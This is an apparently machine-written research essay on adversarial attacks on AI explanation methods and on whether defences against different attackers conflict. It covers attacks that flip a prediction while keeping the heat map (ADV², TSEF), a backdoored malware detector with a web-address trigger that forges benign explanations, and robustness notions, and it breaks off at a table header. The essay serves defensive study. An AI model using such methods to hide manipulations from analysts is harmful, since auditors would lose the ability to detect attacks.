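# Do Defences of AI Explanations Against Different Attackers Conflict?

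## What attackers want from an explanation, and what it means for defences to conflict

Many AI systems return a prediction with an explanation of it. A program that screens Android apps for malware may label an app malicious and score each of the app's features (the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls, the web addresses in its code) by how strongly that feature pushed the model towards the label. Scores shown as colours over the input form a heat map, which an analyst uses to decide whether to trust the label. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, assumed that an expert typically looks at the ten highest-scoring features.

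Suppose two attackers target this system. The model correctly calls an app malicious, and the first attacker wants to scramble the map without changing that label, so that the analyst sees ten harmless features, takes the alarm for a mistake and lets the app through. The second attacker has added something to a malicious app that makes the model call it benign. An accurate map would highlight the addition and reveal the attack, so the second attacker wants the map to look just as it did before. A defender can hinder the first attacker by ensuring that a small change to an app never changes its map by much, but this also helps the second attacker. It is an open question how often, and how badly, defences of explanations conflict in this way.

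### How explainers work

An explainer is a method that produces an explanation of a model's prediction on one input. Most research on attacks concerns post-hoc explainers, which work on a model that has already been trained. Noppel and Wressnegger point out in *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on explanations and defences against them, that these explainers are vulnerable because they calculate the explanation separately from the prediction, so an attacker can make the two inconsistent.

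The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as pixel values. The model computes a score $f_c(x)$ for every class $c$, and the predicted class $F(x)$ is the one with the highest score. The explanation is $h(x)$. An explanation that gives a relevance score for each input feature, or for each patch of an image, is called an attribution map. A distance $d(h(x), h(x'))$ between the explanations of two inputs measures how far an attack has moved an explanation.

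One of the oldest explainers for neural networks is the gradient map. It takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the score would move if that feature changed by a tiny amount. On deep networks the result tends to be noisy and scattered. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input $x'$, for example an all-black image, moves in a straight line to $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

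$$h_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

GradCAM is an explainer for image networks with convolutional layers. It takes the grids of activations from a late layer, where each position still corresponds to a position in the image, and weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its activations. It then adds the weighted grids together and stretches the sum to the size of the image. The resulting maps are coarse and smooth, which makes them easy to read. They also depend on the class, so in a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" covers only the dog.

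LIME and SHAP don't need access to the model's internals. LIME cuts an image into patches, greys out random selections of them, records the model's score for each altered image (about 2,000 by default) and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP works the same way but weights the altered inputs so that the coefficients are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payout fairly among players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payout.

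A counterfactual explanation is a second input, close to the original, that the model classifies differently. For a rejected loan application, it could be the same application with a somewhat higher income, which the model would have approved.

Warnecke and colleagues ran six explainers on four security systems and found that the explainers' top-ten features differed considerably. All six disagreed about the top ten for a detector of vulnerabilities in source code. So showing that defences conflict for GradCAM is, on its own, weak evidence that they conflict for LIME.

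How much an attack appears to change an explanation also depends on the distance used. For images, a common choice is the mean squared difference between two maps, while malware researchers often measure the share of the top ten features that two explanations have in common. Reordering the top ten features leaves that share unchanged. If the input has thousands of features, an attacker may even replace all ten with little effect on the mean squared difference.

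### What attackers want

Attacks on explanations grew out of attacks on predictions. An attacker makes an adversarial example $x'$ by changing an input $x$ slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the model $F$ misclassifies $x'$ ($F(x') \neq F(x)$).

Baniecki and Biecek (2023) note in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* that counterfactual explanations are closely related to adversarial examples, except that their purpose is to inform. They credit Ghorbani and colleagues with the first use of adversarial examples to attack explanations. That algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to an image in the direction that most alters its attribution map, while limiting the change to each pixel and keeping the predicted class the same.

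Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer generates worst-case altered inputs against the current model at each step and trains the model to handle them correctly. The developer therefore has to choose which attack to train against.

An attacker can have several goals when a model also explains its predictions. Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks by whether the attacker alters, preserves or ignores each of the two outputs, the prediction and the explanation. Noppel's doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), adds the explanation-only attack to the original four.

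| Attack | Prediction | Explanation | What the attacker might want in malware screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | alter | ignore | Malware passes as benign; the map can look like anything |
| Explanation-only | ignore | alter | Maps become useless, whatever the label |
| Prediction-preserving | preserve | alter | The alarm stands, but the map points to harmless features |
| Explanation-preserving | alter | preserve | Malware passes as benign and the map shows no trace of the trick |
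| Dual | alter | alter | Malware passes as benign and the map offers reasons to believe it |

An input that changes neither output is not an attack. Names for the attacks vary across papers and sometimes clash. In the table's terms, the "red-herring" attack in Baniecki and Biecek's list of backdoor attacks is a dual attack, and the "full disguise" attack is explanation-preserving. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) uses "dual-target" for an attack that forces a chosen label while keeping the explanation consistent with the original class, so that attack is also explanation-preserving.

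Attackers who want to alter a result can have different goals. A targeted attacker wants one chosen result, such as a particular class or a particular map. An untargeted attacker accepts any result that differs enough from the original, for instance one in which the ten features that were most relevant are no longer in the top ten. Noppel also describes attacks in between, where the map that the attacker wants depends on the input, such as an inverted version of each original map. The difference matters to a defender because a requirement that forces explanations to change in some circumstance may hinder a targeted attacker but not an untargeted one.

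"Preserving" an explanation means keeping it close to some reference, which has to be specified. Noppel argues that a hand-drawn annotation of the "right" features would be a poor choice for the attacker, because an honestly trained model may not produce such a map, and the mismatch could reveal the manipulation. The safer choice is the map that an honestly trained model would have produced.

Both attackers in the malware scene have real counterparts. In *eXIAA*, Pesce and Wei (2025) altered images so that gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and a variant of SHAP changed dramatically while the predicted probabilities stayed the same. They did this on two standard image classifiers, using only the models' outputs and explanations. Conversely, the 2026 time-series attack made models predict chosen labels while keeping explanations close to the originals, on four benchmarks and against three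 explainers.

### What attackers can change

A threat model covers the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker can change. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can compute gradients and use them to search for a good perturbation, while one without it has to work from the model's outputs. Noppel groups what the attacker can change into four levels of access.

Most research assumes that the attacker can change only the input. Changes to an image must usually be hard to see, while changes to malware must usually leave the app able to run. This limits the malware attacker to features they can add without breaking the app, such as web addresses that it never contacts.

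An attacker may instead tamper with the training data, but such attacks on explanations are rare and take a lot of work. In a master's thesis that Noppel describes, the attack worked in some settings, but only after the attacker altered every batch of the training data, and using a different graphics card or batch order made it fail.

Access to the model gives an attacker far more power. Someone who supplies a model, or breaks into where it is stored, can change its weights directly, as long as it still does well enough on the customer's tests. Noppel tried a dual attack, on both the prediction and the explanation, against an Android malware detector built on the features of an older system called Drebin. Noppel used ten rarely used web addresses as a trigger and retrained the model to classify any malicious app containing them as benign, with the ten most common features of harmless apps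 at the top of its explanation. The attack worked on every malicious app in the test set, and the top ten features overlapped with the chosen ones by 99.9% on average. On apps without the trigger, the model's F1 score (a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms) was 0.672, against 0.679 before the attack, so a routine test of that score would have raised little suspicion. The detector was mediocre to begin with and the test apps date from 2015 and 2016, so the result is better evidence of how completely an attacker can rewrite a top-ten list than of the state of malware detection.

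At the system level, the attacker controls everything that outsiders see. A company could make its decisions with a biased model and take the explanations from a second, unbiased model that reaches the same decision in that case. The attacker is often the system's owner, and the target is an auditor or a customer. Noppel does not rank the system level above all the others, because a company that runs a system can overwrite its outputs but may be unable to change the data on which somebody else trained the model.

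Some attackers use explanations to learn secrets, such as whether a given person's record was in the training data. They do not fit in the table because they need not alter anything, but they still matter to whether defences conflict, since a defender may have to keep explanations both truthful and uninformative.

### Where the question comes from

Warnecke and colleagues called an explainer robust if no adversarial perturbation can decouple its relevance scores from the prediction. Defending against this involves two goals, because an attacker can change the scores while keeping the prediction, or change the prediction while keeping the scores. Evaluations do not always include both attacks. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026), which presents a classifier with built-in explanations, lists perturbations that change the prediction and perturbations that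 change the explanation but not the label. It does not list attacks that change the prediction while deliberately keeping the explanation.

To separate these cases, Noppel and Wressnegger collected the requirements that researchers had placed on explanations, which they call robustness notions, and asked which attackers each one would stop. A robustness notion specifies precisely which pairs of inputs must have similar explanations, and how similar. They concluded that a defender can choose a notion to suit one expected attacker, but that the properties needed against several attackers with different goals might conflict. Their argument for this is short and informal, and it led them to ask, as their first open research question, to what extent the notions required by different threat models and attack goals conflict. Noppel's dissertation, defended in April 2026, still lists the question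 as open.

Conflicts between defences can differ greatly in seriousness, so describing the extent of conflict requires a scale. Three grades are enough to sort the known cases.

The most severe kind of conflict is logical incompatibility, where no system can meet both requirements. This happens when one rule requires two explanations to be close together and another requires the same two to be far apart. Only a proof can establish logical incompatibility, and a single system that meets both requirements refutes it. Repeated failures to build such a system would show only that the task is hard.

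The middle grade is an adverse side effect, where both requirements can hold at once but a common way of meeting one helps the other attacker. For example, a training method might keep maps steady by making them all look much alike. This would stop an attacker who wants to scramble a map, but it would help an attacker who wants to flip the prediction unnoticed, because the map would stay the same. A different training method might stop the first attacker without helping the second. Experiments are the natural evidence for this grade. They need to measure both attackers on the same defended model, because testing a defence only against the attack it was built for cannot reveal the side effect.

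In the mildest grade of conflict, both requirements can hold and neither defence helps the other attacker, but the defences compete for accuracy, computation or detail in the explanation. SmoothGrad, for example, steadies an attribution map by averaging the maps of about 50 noisy copies of the input, which multiplies the computing time by about 50. A defender who also wants to compare several explainers on every input needs that extra time for each explainer smoothed this way. More hardware can ease a conflict over computation, but it will not restore detail that a defence has removed from the map.

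Each grade applies to a pair of requirements as stated, including their numerical thresholds. Noppel and Wressnegger treat the same notion with a different threshold as a different notion, which makes sense because two requirements that cannot both be met at strict thresholds may be compatible at looser ones. The explainer and the attacker's level of access can also change the grade. Each case below is therefore graded only for the requirements, explainers and access that its proof or experiment covers.

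## Stable explanations and the attacker who wants them stable

Noppel writes every robustness notion in the same form: if two inputs meet certain restrictions, their explanations must meet certain constraints.

$$\text{restrictions}(x, x') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{constraints}(x, x')$$

The restrictions determine which pairs of inputs a notion covers, and the constraints limit how much the explanations of such a pair may differ. A system can meet a notion around one input $x$, meaning the implication holds for that $x$ and every possible $x'$, or in general, meaning it holds for every pair of inputs.

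### Restrictions, constraints and the hierarchy

Noppel uses two restrictions, separately or together. The same-class restriction limits a notion to pairs with the same predicted class, $F(x) = F(x')$. The nearby restriction limits it to pairs within a fixed radius $r$ of each other, $d_X(x, x') \le r$. Noppel uses the same-class restriction on the grounds that the question being explained changes with the class ("why is this a cat?" instead of "why is this a dog?"), so a larger change in the map is legitimate.

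There are three constraints:

- **Equal:** $h(x) = h(x')$.
- **Similar:** $d(h(x), h(x')) \le \varepsilon$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$.
- **Lipschitz:** $d(h(x), h(x')) \le K \, d_X(x, x')$ for a fixed $K$, so that the explanations may differ only in proportion to the distance between the inputs.

Noppel's versions also allow one explanation to be multiplied by a positive factor before the comparison, since only relative relevance matters. The formulas here omit this factor because display software usually scales maps to run from 0 to 1.

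A defender can combine any of the three constraints with neither restriction, either one, or both, which makes twelve notions. Researchers don't always say which one they mean. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined max-sensitivity as the largest distance between the map of $x$ and the map of any input within radius $r$. Keeping this number at or below $\varepsilon$ amounts to applying the similar constraint to all nearby inputs, whatever their class. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) also uses the name max-sensitivity, but considers only nearby inputs with the same model output. An explainer whose maps change sharply whenever the class changes could do badly on Yeh and colleagues' measure and perfectly on the other.

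Noppel arranges the twelve notions in a hierarchy in which stricter notions imply weaker ones. Adding a restriction weakens a notion, because it then covers fewer pairs. Equal explanations are also similar, and they satisfy the Lipschitz constraint for any $K$. For nearby inputs, the Lipschitz constraint implies similarity if $\varepsilon \ge Kr$, because inputs at most $r$ apart have explanations at most $Kr$ apart. (A lemma in the 2024 paper reverses this inequality, and the dissertation corrects it.) Similarity doesn't imply the Lipschitz constraint, because it allows explanations to differ by up to $\varepsilon$ even when the inputs are almost identical, whereas the Lipschitz constraint requires explanations to converge as the inputs do.

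An input space is connected if a continuous path within it joins any two inputs. If the space is connected and inputs within $r$ of each other must have equal explanations, then all inputs have the same explanation, because any such path can be divided into steps no longer than $r$ and the explanation can't change at any step. This no longer follows if the rule applies only to inputs of the same class, since a class can consist of several separate regions and each region can have its own explanation. It also doesn't follow if nearby inputs need only have similar explanations, since changes of up to $\varepsilon$ at each step can add up to a large one.

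Noppel dismisses three of the twelve notions as too strict to be useful: equal explanations for all inputs, similar explanations for all inputs, and equal explanations throughout each class. Lipschitz stability is a more common requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists it as an axiom and adds that raw gradient maps violate it in practice, which was a main reason for inventing SmoothGrad.

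### The three-step dilemma

Noppel and Wressnegger set out the problem by following a defender who expects more and more kinds of attacker.

At first, the defender expects only prediction-preserving attackers, so a same-class notion of stability, which covers only pairs of inputs with the same predicted class, is enough. A dual attacker gets around it by changing the class as well as the explanation map.

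The defender can respond by dropping the same-class restriction, so that all nearby inputs must have similar maps. A dual attacker then loses control of the map. But the change helps an explanation-preserving attacker, because any nearby input they find with the class they want is guaranteed to have a map close to the original. The dual attacker still gets the false label along with such a map, so the defence has turned a dual attack into an explanation-preserving attack.

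To stop explanation-preserving attackers, the defender can add a change-on-flip requirement, under which the explanation must differ by more than a set amount $\tau$ whenever the predicted class differs. This helps an untargeted dual attacker, who wants a false label and any map far from the original. That attacker now only has to change the label, because the defence ensures that the map changes too.

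| Requirement for nearby inputs | Map when the class stays the same | Map when the class changes | Attackers it hinders | Attackers it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability within a class | Within $\varepsilon$ | No requirement | Prediction-preserving | None |
| Stability for all pairs | Within $\varepsilon$ | Within $\varepsilon$ | Prediction-preserving, dual | Explanation-preserving |
| Stability within a class and change on flip | Within $\varepsilon$ | Moves by more than $\tau$ | Prediction-preserving, explanation-preserving | Untargeted dual |

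Noppel goes further than the table, writing that a defender who implements any notion in the hierarchy supports explanation-preserving attackers. This is too strong for the same-class notions. They don't limit how far the map moves when the class changes, so a system can meet them even if its map changes sharply every time the class does. A particular way of meeting them, such as heavy smoothing, might also steady the map across class boundaries, but that would be a side effect of the method, and measuring it takes experiments on trained models.

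### When stability and change on flip contradict each other

The following derivation is not in Noppel's dissertation, though it reuses the walk along a path. It concerns two requirements:

$$d_X(x, x') \le r \;\Rightarrow\; d(h(x), h(x')) \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{(stability for all nearby pairs)}$$

$$F(x) \ne F(x') \;\Rightarrow\; d(h(x), h(x')) > \tau \qquad \text{(change on flip)}$$

Assume that the input space is connected and that the model predicts at least two classes. Take one input from each of two classes and walk from one to the other in steps no longer than $r$. The label at the end differs from the label at the start, so it must change during at least one step. The inputs before and after that step are within $r$ of each other and differ in class, so both requirements apply to them:

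$$\tau < d(h(x), h(x')) \le \varepsilon$$

The two requirements are logically incompatible if $\tau \ge \varepsilon$. This holds for every explainer and every way of training the model, and making the radius smaller doesn't help.

Work on ordinary adversarial examples has already shown that flips exist within any radius. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) used this fact in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* to argue that no classifier with more than one class can be robust at every point. In one of their examples, a single-feature classifier correctly classifies all five of its training points. Its boundary is at about 0.695 and one of the points is at 0.7, so a change of about 0.005 is enough to flip that point's label.

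If $\tau$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, a system can meet both requirements. With two classes, for example, it could give each class one fixed map and choose maps whose distance from each other is between $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$. But this may not help much in practice. The stability requirement allows the map to move by up to $\varepsilon$ without a flip, so a move of less than $\varepsilon$ on a flip may look like ordinary variation.

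The Lipschitz constraint is even more restrictive: if it holds across all inputs, it is incompatible with every change-on-flip requirement that has a positive threshold $\tau$. The walk works for any step length, so there are pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary that are arbitrarily close together. As the inputs get closer, the constraint forces the distance between their maps towards zero, so it eventually falls below $\tau$.

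Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) proved a closely related theorem in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*. They call an explanation locally faithful if it changes by at least a fixed multiple of the change in the model's output. If the output jumps at some input, a locally faithful explanation must jump too, so it can't be stable there. They suggest smoothing the model, or requiring stability only away from the jumps. Smoothing doesn't remove the problem when the output is the predicted class, because the label jumps at the boundary between classes however smoothly the underlying scores vary.

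Requiring stability only away from the jumps works, and one of several ways to do it is to require stability only within a class. The stability requirement then applies to pairs with the same class and the change-on-flip requirement to pairs with different classes, so no pair has to satisfy both.

Another option is to require stability only around inputs that are far enough from the boundary. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. If the margin of $x$ is larger than $r$, every input within $r$ has the same class as $x$, so the change-on-flip requirement doesn't apply to any of them. An attacker who can change $x$ by at most $r$ can't flip its label, so explanation-preserving and dual attacks on $x$ both fail, whatever the explanation map. A defence against ordinary adversarial examples can therefore reduce the conflict between defences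 of explanations by enlarging margins. It can't remove the conflict everywhere, because margins shrink to zero towards the boundary. How much the conflict matters in practice depends on how many of the inputs the system receives have a margin smaller than the attacker's budget.

A model could also decline to answer near the boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra class for inputs whose prediction the system can't certify. If this class forms a zone wider than $r$ between the ordinary classes, no two inputs from different ordinary classes are within $r$ of each other, and the map can change inside the zone. Across a zone only slightly wider than $r$, the map can change by up to $2\varepsilon$ in total, and a larger change needs a wider zone. The change-on-flip requirement must also exempt the border between an ordinary class and the extra class, or the contradiction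 returns there. The drawback is that the system gives no answer for some inputs, though ideally these mostly lie where real data doesn't occur.

The derivation needs a small adjustment for malware because the input space is discrete, with each feature either present or absent. If the distance between two apps is the number of features in which they differ, a radius below 1 covers no pairs of different apps. With a radius of 1, the walk works again, because changing one feature at a time turns a benign app into a malicious one, and the label must flip at some step. But some feature combinations along the way may not be working apps, so if the defender counts only working apps, the contradiction might never arise, or might arise only at a larger radius.

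### A two-feature example

For example, a model with two features might predict class A if the score $x_1 - x_2$ is positive and class B if it is negative. The inputs (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) are about 0.057 apart and lie on opposite sides of the boundary, each with a margin of about 0.028.

Noppel and Wressnegger point out that Simple Gradients, a standard form of gradient map, takes the absolute value of each derivative. The score's derivative is 1 with respect to $x_1$ and −1 with respect to $x_2$, so the absolute map is (1, 1) for every input. This explainer meets all twelve notions in the hierarchy, but its map doesn't show the flip, so an attacker who moves from one input to the other preserves the explanation with no extra effort.

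A signed map of the predicted class behaves very differently. For (0.52, 0.48) the model predicts A, whose score is $x_1 - x_2$, so the map is (1, −1). For (0.48, 0.52) it predicts B, whose score is $x_2 - x_1$, so the map is (−1, 1). The distance between the two maps is

$$\sqrt{(1-(-1))^2 + (-1-1)^2} = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$$

Scaling each map to run from 0 to 1 first gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are still about 1.41 apart.

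The signed map never changes within a class, so the explainer meets even the strictest notion of same-class stability. It also meets a change-on-flip requirement for any $\tau$ below 2.83. The two requirements are therefore logically compatible, and a defender could in principle stop both attackers in the malware scene. A conflict arises only if the defender also demands stability when the label changes, which the map-scrambling attack doesn't call for because it never changes the label.

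Keeping the signs isn't enough to reveal the flip, since an explainer that always explains the score of class A returns (1, −1) on both sides of the boundary. The signed map above reveals the flip because its explainer switches to explaining whichever class the model predicts.

Taking absolute values can undo this switch in other models besides the toy one. In any two-class model that outputs probabilities, the two probabilities add up to 1, so a feature that raises one lowers the other at the same rate. The gradients for the two classes therefore differ only in sign, and their absolute values are identical. Malware detection usually has just two classes, so a defender there who wants the map to change when the predicted class flips has good reason to avoid absolute gradients of the probabilities. With more than two classes, the absolute maps of different classes generally differ.

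### Why stability alone is not enough

An explainer that returned the same heat map for every app would be perfectly stable. It would satisfy the Lipschitz constraint with $K = 0$ and the similar constraint with $\varepsilon = 0$. It would also be useless to the analyst and ideal for an explanation-preserving attacker. Yeh and colleagues noted more generally that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity. If a defence is judged only by how little its maps change, it could therefore score well because its maps carry little information.

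Yeh and colleagues' remedy was to measure infidelity alongside sensitivity. Infidelity checks whether a map correctly predicts how the model's score responds when a random perturbation $I$ is subtracted from the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top h(x) - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

In the two-feature example, let $I$ change each feature independently by a random amount with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The signed map (1, −1) predicts the change in class A's score exactly, so its infidelity is 0. A blank map (0, 0) has an infidelity of $2\sigma^2$ and the absolute map (1, 1) has $4\sigma^2$, so by this measure the absolute map is worse than the blank one. This comparison is a little unfair, since people read absolute maps only for the strength of each feature's influence, which (1, 1) gets right.

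An explanation can become more stable without becoming less faithful. Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing a map, as SmoothGrad does, often lowers both sensitivity and infidelity if the smoothing is moderate. A defender therefore has to measure both stability and fidelity rather than assume that a more stable map is less faithful.

Low infidelity doesn't guarantee that a map will change when the label flips, though. The map (1, −1) for class A has zero infidelity everywhere, yet is the same on both sides of the boundary. Infidelity concerns changes in the score, while the label depends on the score's sign. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) noted in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that gradient explanations have this gap because a gradient determines a function only up to an added constant, so two inputs can have the same gradient and different labels.

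Dasgupta and colleagues proposed a property called consistency, which holds when inputs with the same explanation also have the same prediction. Equivalently, inputs with different predictions must have different explanations, which is a change-on-flip requirement with $\tau = 0$. They had no attacker in mind and wanted explanations to reflect the model accurately, so a mild form of change on flip is desirable even without a security threat. They proved that SHAP is consistent, because its scores add up to the prediction minus a constant. With $\tau = 0$, however, the change in the explanation may be too small for anyone to see.

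Sengupta and colleagues introduced local faithfulness for a similar purpose, to rule out explanations that stay constant whatever the model does, but their condition also rules out some accurate ones. Between the two inputs in the example, class A's score drops from 0.04 to −0.04 while its gradient stays at (1, −1), so the gradient isn't locally faithful, even though it describes a linear model perfectly. A constant map can correctly show how each feature affects the score and still be useless for detecting a changed label.

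### Does a changed map help the attacker?

The last step of the dilemma relies on the claim that change on flip benefits an untargeted dual attacker. This claim is formally correct. To defeat that attacker, the map must stay within $\varepsilon$ when the label flips, but to defeat an explanation-preserving attacker, it must move by more than $\tau$ on the same flip. If $\tau \ge \varepsilon$ and the attacker can flip the label, no explainer can do both. The two defences are then logically incompatible, and only a margin larger than the attacker's budget avoids the conflict.

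It is less clear that the attacker gains anything from the changed map. Noppel defines success for an untargeted attack as distance from the original map, but most real attackers want something more specific, such as convincing an analyst that the label is correct. Noppel and Wressnegger mention that robust explanations can help detect malicious inputs, for instance by highlighting a backdoor's trigger. If an attacker gets malware past the model and the changed map highlights the manipulation, the attack succeeds under Noppel's definition, but the attacker may well be caught because of the map.

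However, a change in the map can serve as an alarm only if someone can notice it, and the analyst usually sees the manipulated app without the original to compare it with. A defender can partly get around this by making slightly altered copies of each input and comparing their maps. In the two-feature example, some copies of (0.48, 0.52) with random changes of around 0.05 would land on the other side of the boundary, and their maps would be reversed. But an unmanipulated input near the boundary would set off the same alarm, and an attacker with a larger budget could push the input further across, where the copies' maps all agree.

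The direction of the change matters more than its size. Suppose an attacker adds ten web addresses to a malicious app so that the model classifies it as benign. An accurate explainer would rank those ten addresses highest, which should make an analyst suspicious. An explainer with one fixed map per class would show the usual map for benign apps, full of harmless features, which would give the analyst a reason to believe the false label. Both maps could be equally far from the original and satisfy the same change-on-flip requirement. In the second case, the defence produces the kind of map a dual attacker would otherwise have had to forge.

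The harm Noppel describes therefore occurs with some explainers but not others, and $\tau$ doesn't distinguish between them. It would be more useful to require that when the label flips, the explanation gives high relevance to the features that caused the flip. This requirement is harder to state precisely, since the defender doesn't know which features the attacker changed, and it helps only if the person reading the map recognises those features as out of place.

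## Attacks that change the prediction and keep the heat map

A stable explainer guarantees that an attacker who wants to change the prediction and keep the heat map will get a map close to the original, but the attacker may not need that guarantee. Since 2018, experiments on ordinary models without stabilised explanations have found many inputs that are close to the original and have a wrong label but almost the same map.

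### The first systematic attack

When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, began this line of work, other researchers were proposing heat maps as a safeguard against adversarial examples. A prediction-only attack usually disturbs the map as well as the label, so a strange map could reveal it. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a second goal. Their attack, ADV², assumes full knowledge of the model and the explainer and searches for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

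$$\ell(f(x'), c) + \lambda\, \lVert h(x') - m \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le r$$

The first term is small when the model confidently predicts the attacker's chosen class $c$, and the second is small when the map is close to the attacker's chosen map $m$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and the constraint limits how much any pixel may change. The attack is explanation-preserving if $m$ is the original map and a targeted dual attack otherwise, so both attackers can use the same method.

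Zhang and colleagues tested four explainers that work in different ways:

- **Gradient** is the gradient map with absolute values.
- **CAM**, the predecessor of GradCAM, weights the activation grids of a late layer by the network's final-layer weights.
- **MASK** searches for a small region of the image whose replacement with noise sharply lowers the class score.
- **RTS** trains a second neural network to draw the map in a single pass.

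They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, each time trying to make it predict a randomly chosen wrong class. They also attacked a skin-cancer classifier that came second in a 2018 competition and sorts images of lesions into seven diseases with 82% accuracy. The table gives the results for the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50 and for the skin-cancer classifier. Map distance is the average difference per pixel from the original map, on a scale from 0 to 1.

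| Explainer | ImageNet: wrong label achieved | ImageNet: map distance, prediction-only attack | ImageNet: map distance, ADV² | Skin cancer: map distance, prediction-only attack | Skin cancer: map distance, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| CAM | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| MASK | 98% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| RTS | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

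Keeping the heat map made the attack almost no less effective at changing the prediction. The prediction-only attack also had a 100% success rate on ImageNet, and the model was just as confident in its wrong answers under both attacks. On a second ImageNet classifier, ADV² succeeded on 96% to 100% of the images.

These success rates measure only whether the label changed, not whether the heat map would pass inspection. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the regions highlighted before and after the attack, dividing their shared area by their combined area. On ResNet-50, the overlap was 0.93 for RTS and 0.65 for MASK, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 under the prediction-only attack. On the skin-cancer images, it exceeded 0.62 for all four explainers. Zhang and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as plausible, a threshold borrowed from object detection. But an overlap of 0.65 leaves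 about a third of the combined area unshared, and they didn't test whether human readers would notice the difference.

### Why the map can stay while the label moves

To test how closely labels and maps are linked, Zhang and colleagues chose both at random. In one test, the target map was a rectangle or circle placed anywhere in the image. ADV² still produced the wrong label on 99% to 100% of the images, and the maps moved close to the random shapes. With CAM, the average distance was 0.04 from the target map and 0.50 from the original. In another test, they tried to make the model assign an image to one wrong class while its map imitated that of an image from a different class. The model gave the intended wrong label on all the images for all four explainers.

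Zhang and colleagues call this looseness the prediction-interpretation gap. They argue that each explainer captures only one aspect of how the classifier behaves, so the attacker has to keep only that aspect unchanged. They cite as evidence that an attack built for one explainer rarely fools another. Attacks built against gradient maps moved CAM maps by 0.24, slightly more than the prediction-only attack did, and attacks built against MASK moved RTS maps by 0.74. However, attacks built against CAM partly carried over to RTS, moving its maps by only 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the prediction-only attack.

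The diagnosis is plausible, but a preserved map can still be accurate. A heat map shows where the evidence for a label is, but little about what that evidence is. If a model mistakes one skin disease for another, an accurate map should cover the lesion for either label. Even the random shapes may have been accurate, because the attack could have moved the evidence for the wrong class into the chosen patch. This is especially likely for MASK, which looks for regions whose removal lowers the score. Covering the patch and seeing whether the wrong label disappears would test this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

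The choice of defence depends on why the heat map stays the same when the prediction changes. If the map is inaccurate, a more faithful explainer should help. If the map is accurate but many labels share it, greater faithfulness won't expose the attack, and the explanation has to include more information.

### Training an explainer to react

Zhang and colleagues' countermeasure, adversarial interpretation distillation, uses the attack during training. It requires an explainer with parameters of its own, so they tried it on RTS. For each training image $x$, they generate an attacked version $x'$ and train the explainer to minimise

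$$-\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert_1$$

Because of the minus sign, this step makes the two maps less alike. Training alternates between this step and the explainer's normal objective, which keeps the maps focused on regions that affect the classifier's score.

The retrained explainer gave nearly the same maps as before on clean images. When Zhang and colleagues ran ADV² against it, the maps of the attacked images clearly differed from the originals. The explainer was also much more sensitive to random noise at two levels, which made the classifier mislabel 3% and 30% of the test images.

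This essentially trains the map to change when the prediction flips, so it conflicts with stability training unless stability training uses only pairs with the same label. Zhang and colleagues didn't try a prediction-preserving attack on the retrained explainer, so any loss of stability is unknown. The example images in their noise test were all misclassified, so they don't show whether the maps also became less stable when the label stayed the same. If they did, the countermeasure would help an attacker who wants to scramble the map.

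The training term also rewards any difference between the maps, even if the new map points to something harmless.

### The attack on time series

More recent explainers are still vulnerable to these attacks. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* introduced TSEF, an attack on classifiers of signals such as heartbeats. The paper tested TSEF against Integrated Gradients and two explainers designed for time series, TimeX and TimeX++, which learn smooth masks over the important stretches of a signal.

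The image attack works less well on time series. A standard attack changes every point slightly, and the study proves that, under certain smoothness assumptions, one step of this kind scatters relevance across the series. The total relevance outside the intended region grows with the number of points outside it, but a believable explanation of a heartbeat highlights one short stretch. TSEF therefore changes only a few connected stretches, altering the trends and rhythms within them. When the researchers removed this restriction, the success rate on one dataset fell from 79% to 49%.

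The experiments used three synthetic datasets, in which the researchers knew which part of each series determined its class, and three real ones: heartbeats (ECG), body movements (PAM) and brain activity (Epilepsy). In one set of tests, the attacker tried to preserve the original map. The table compares TSEF with a prediction-only attack and a version of ADV² adapted to time series. Map agreement measures how well the new map ranks the reference time steps above the others. A perfect score is 1.

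| Dataset | Wrong label: prediction-only | Wrong label: ADV² | Wrong label: TSEF | Map agreement: prediction-only | Map agreement: ADV² | Map agreement: TSEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
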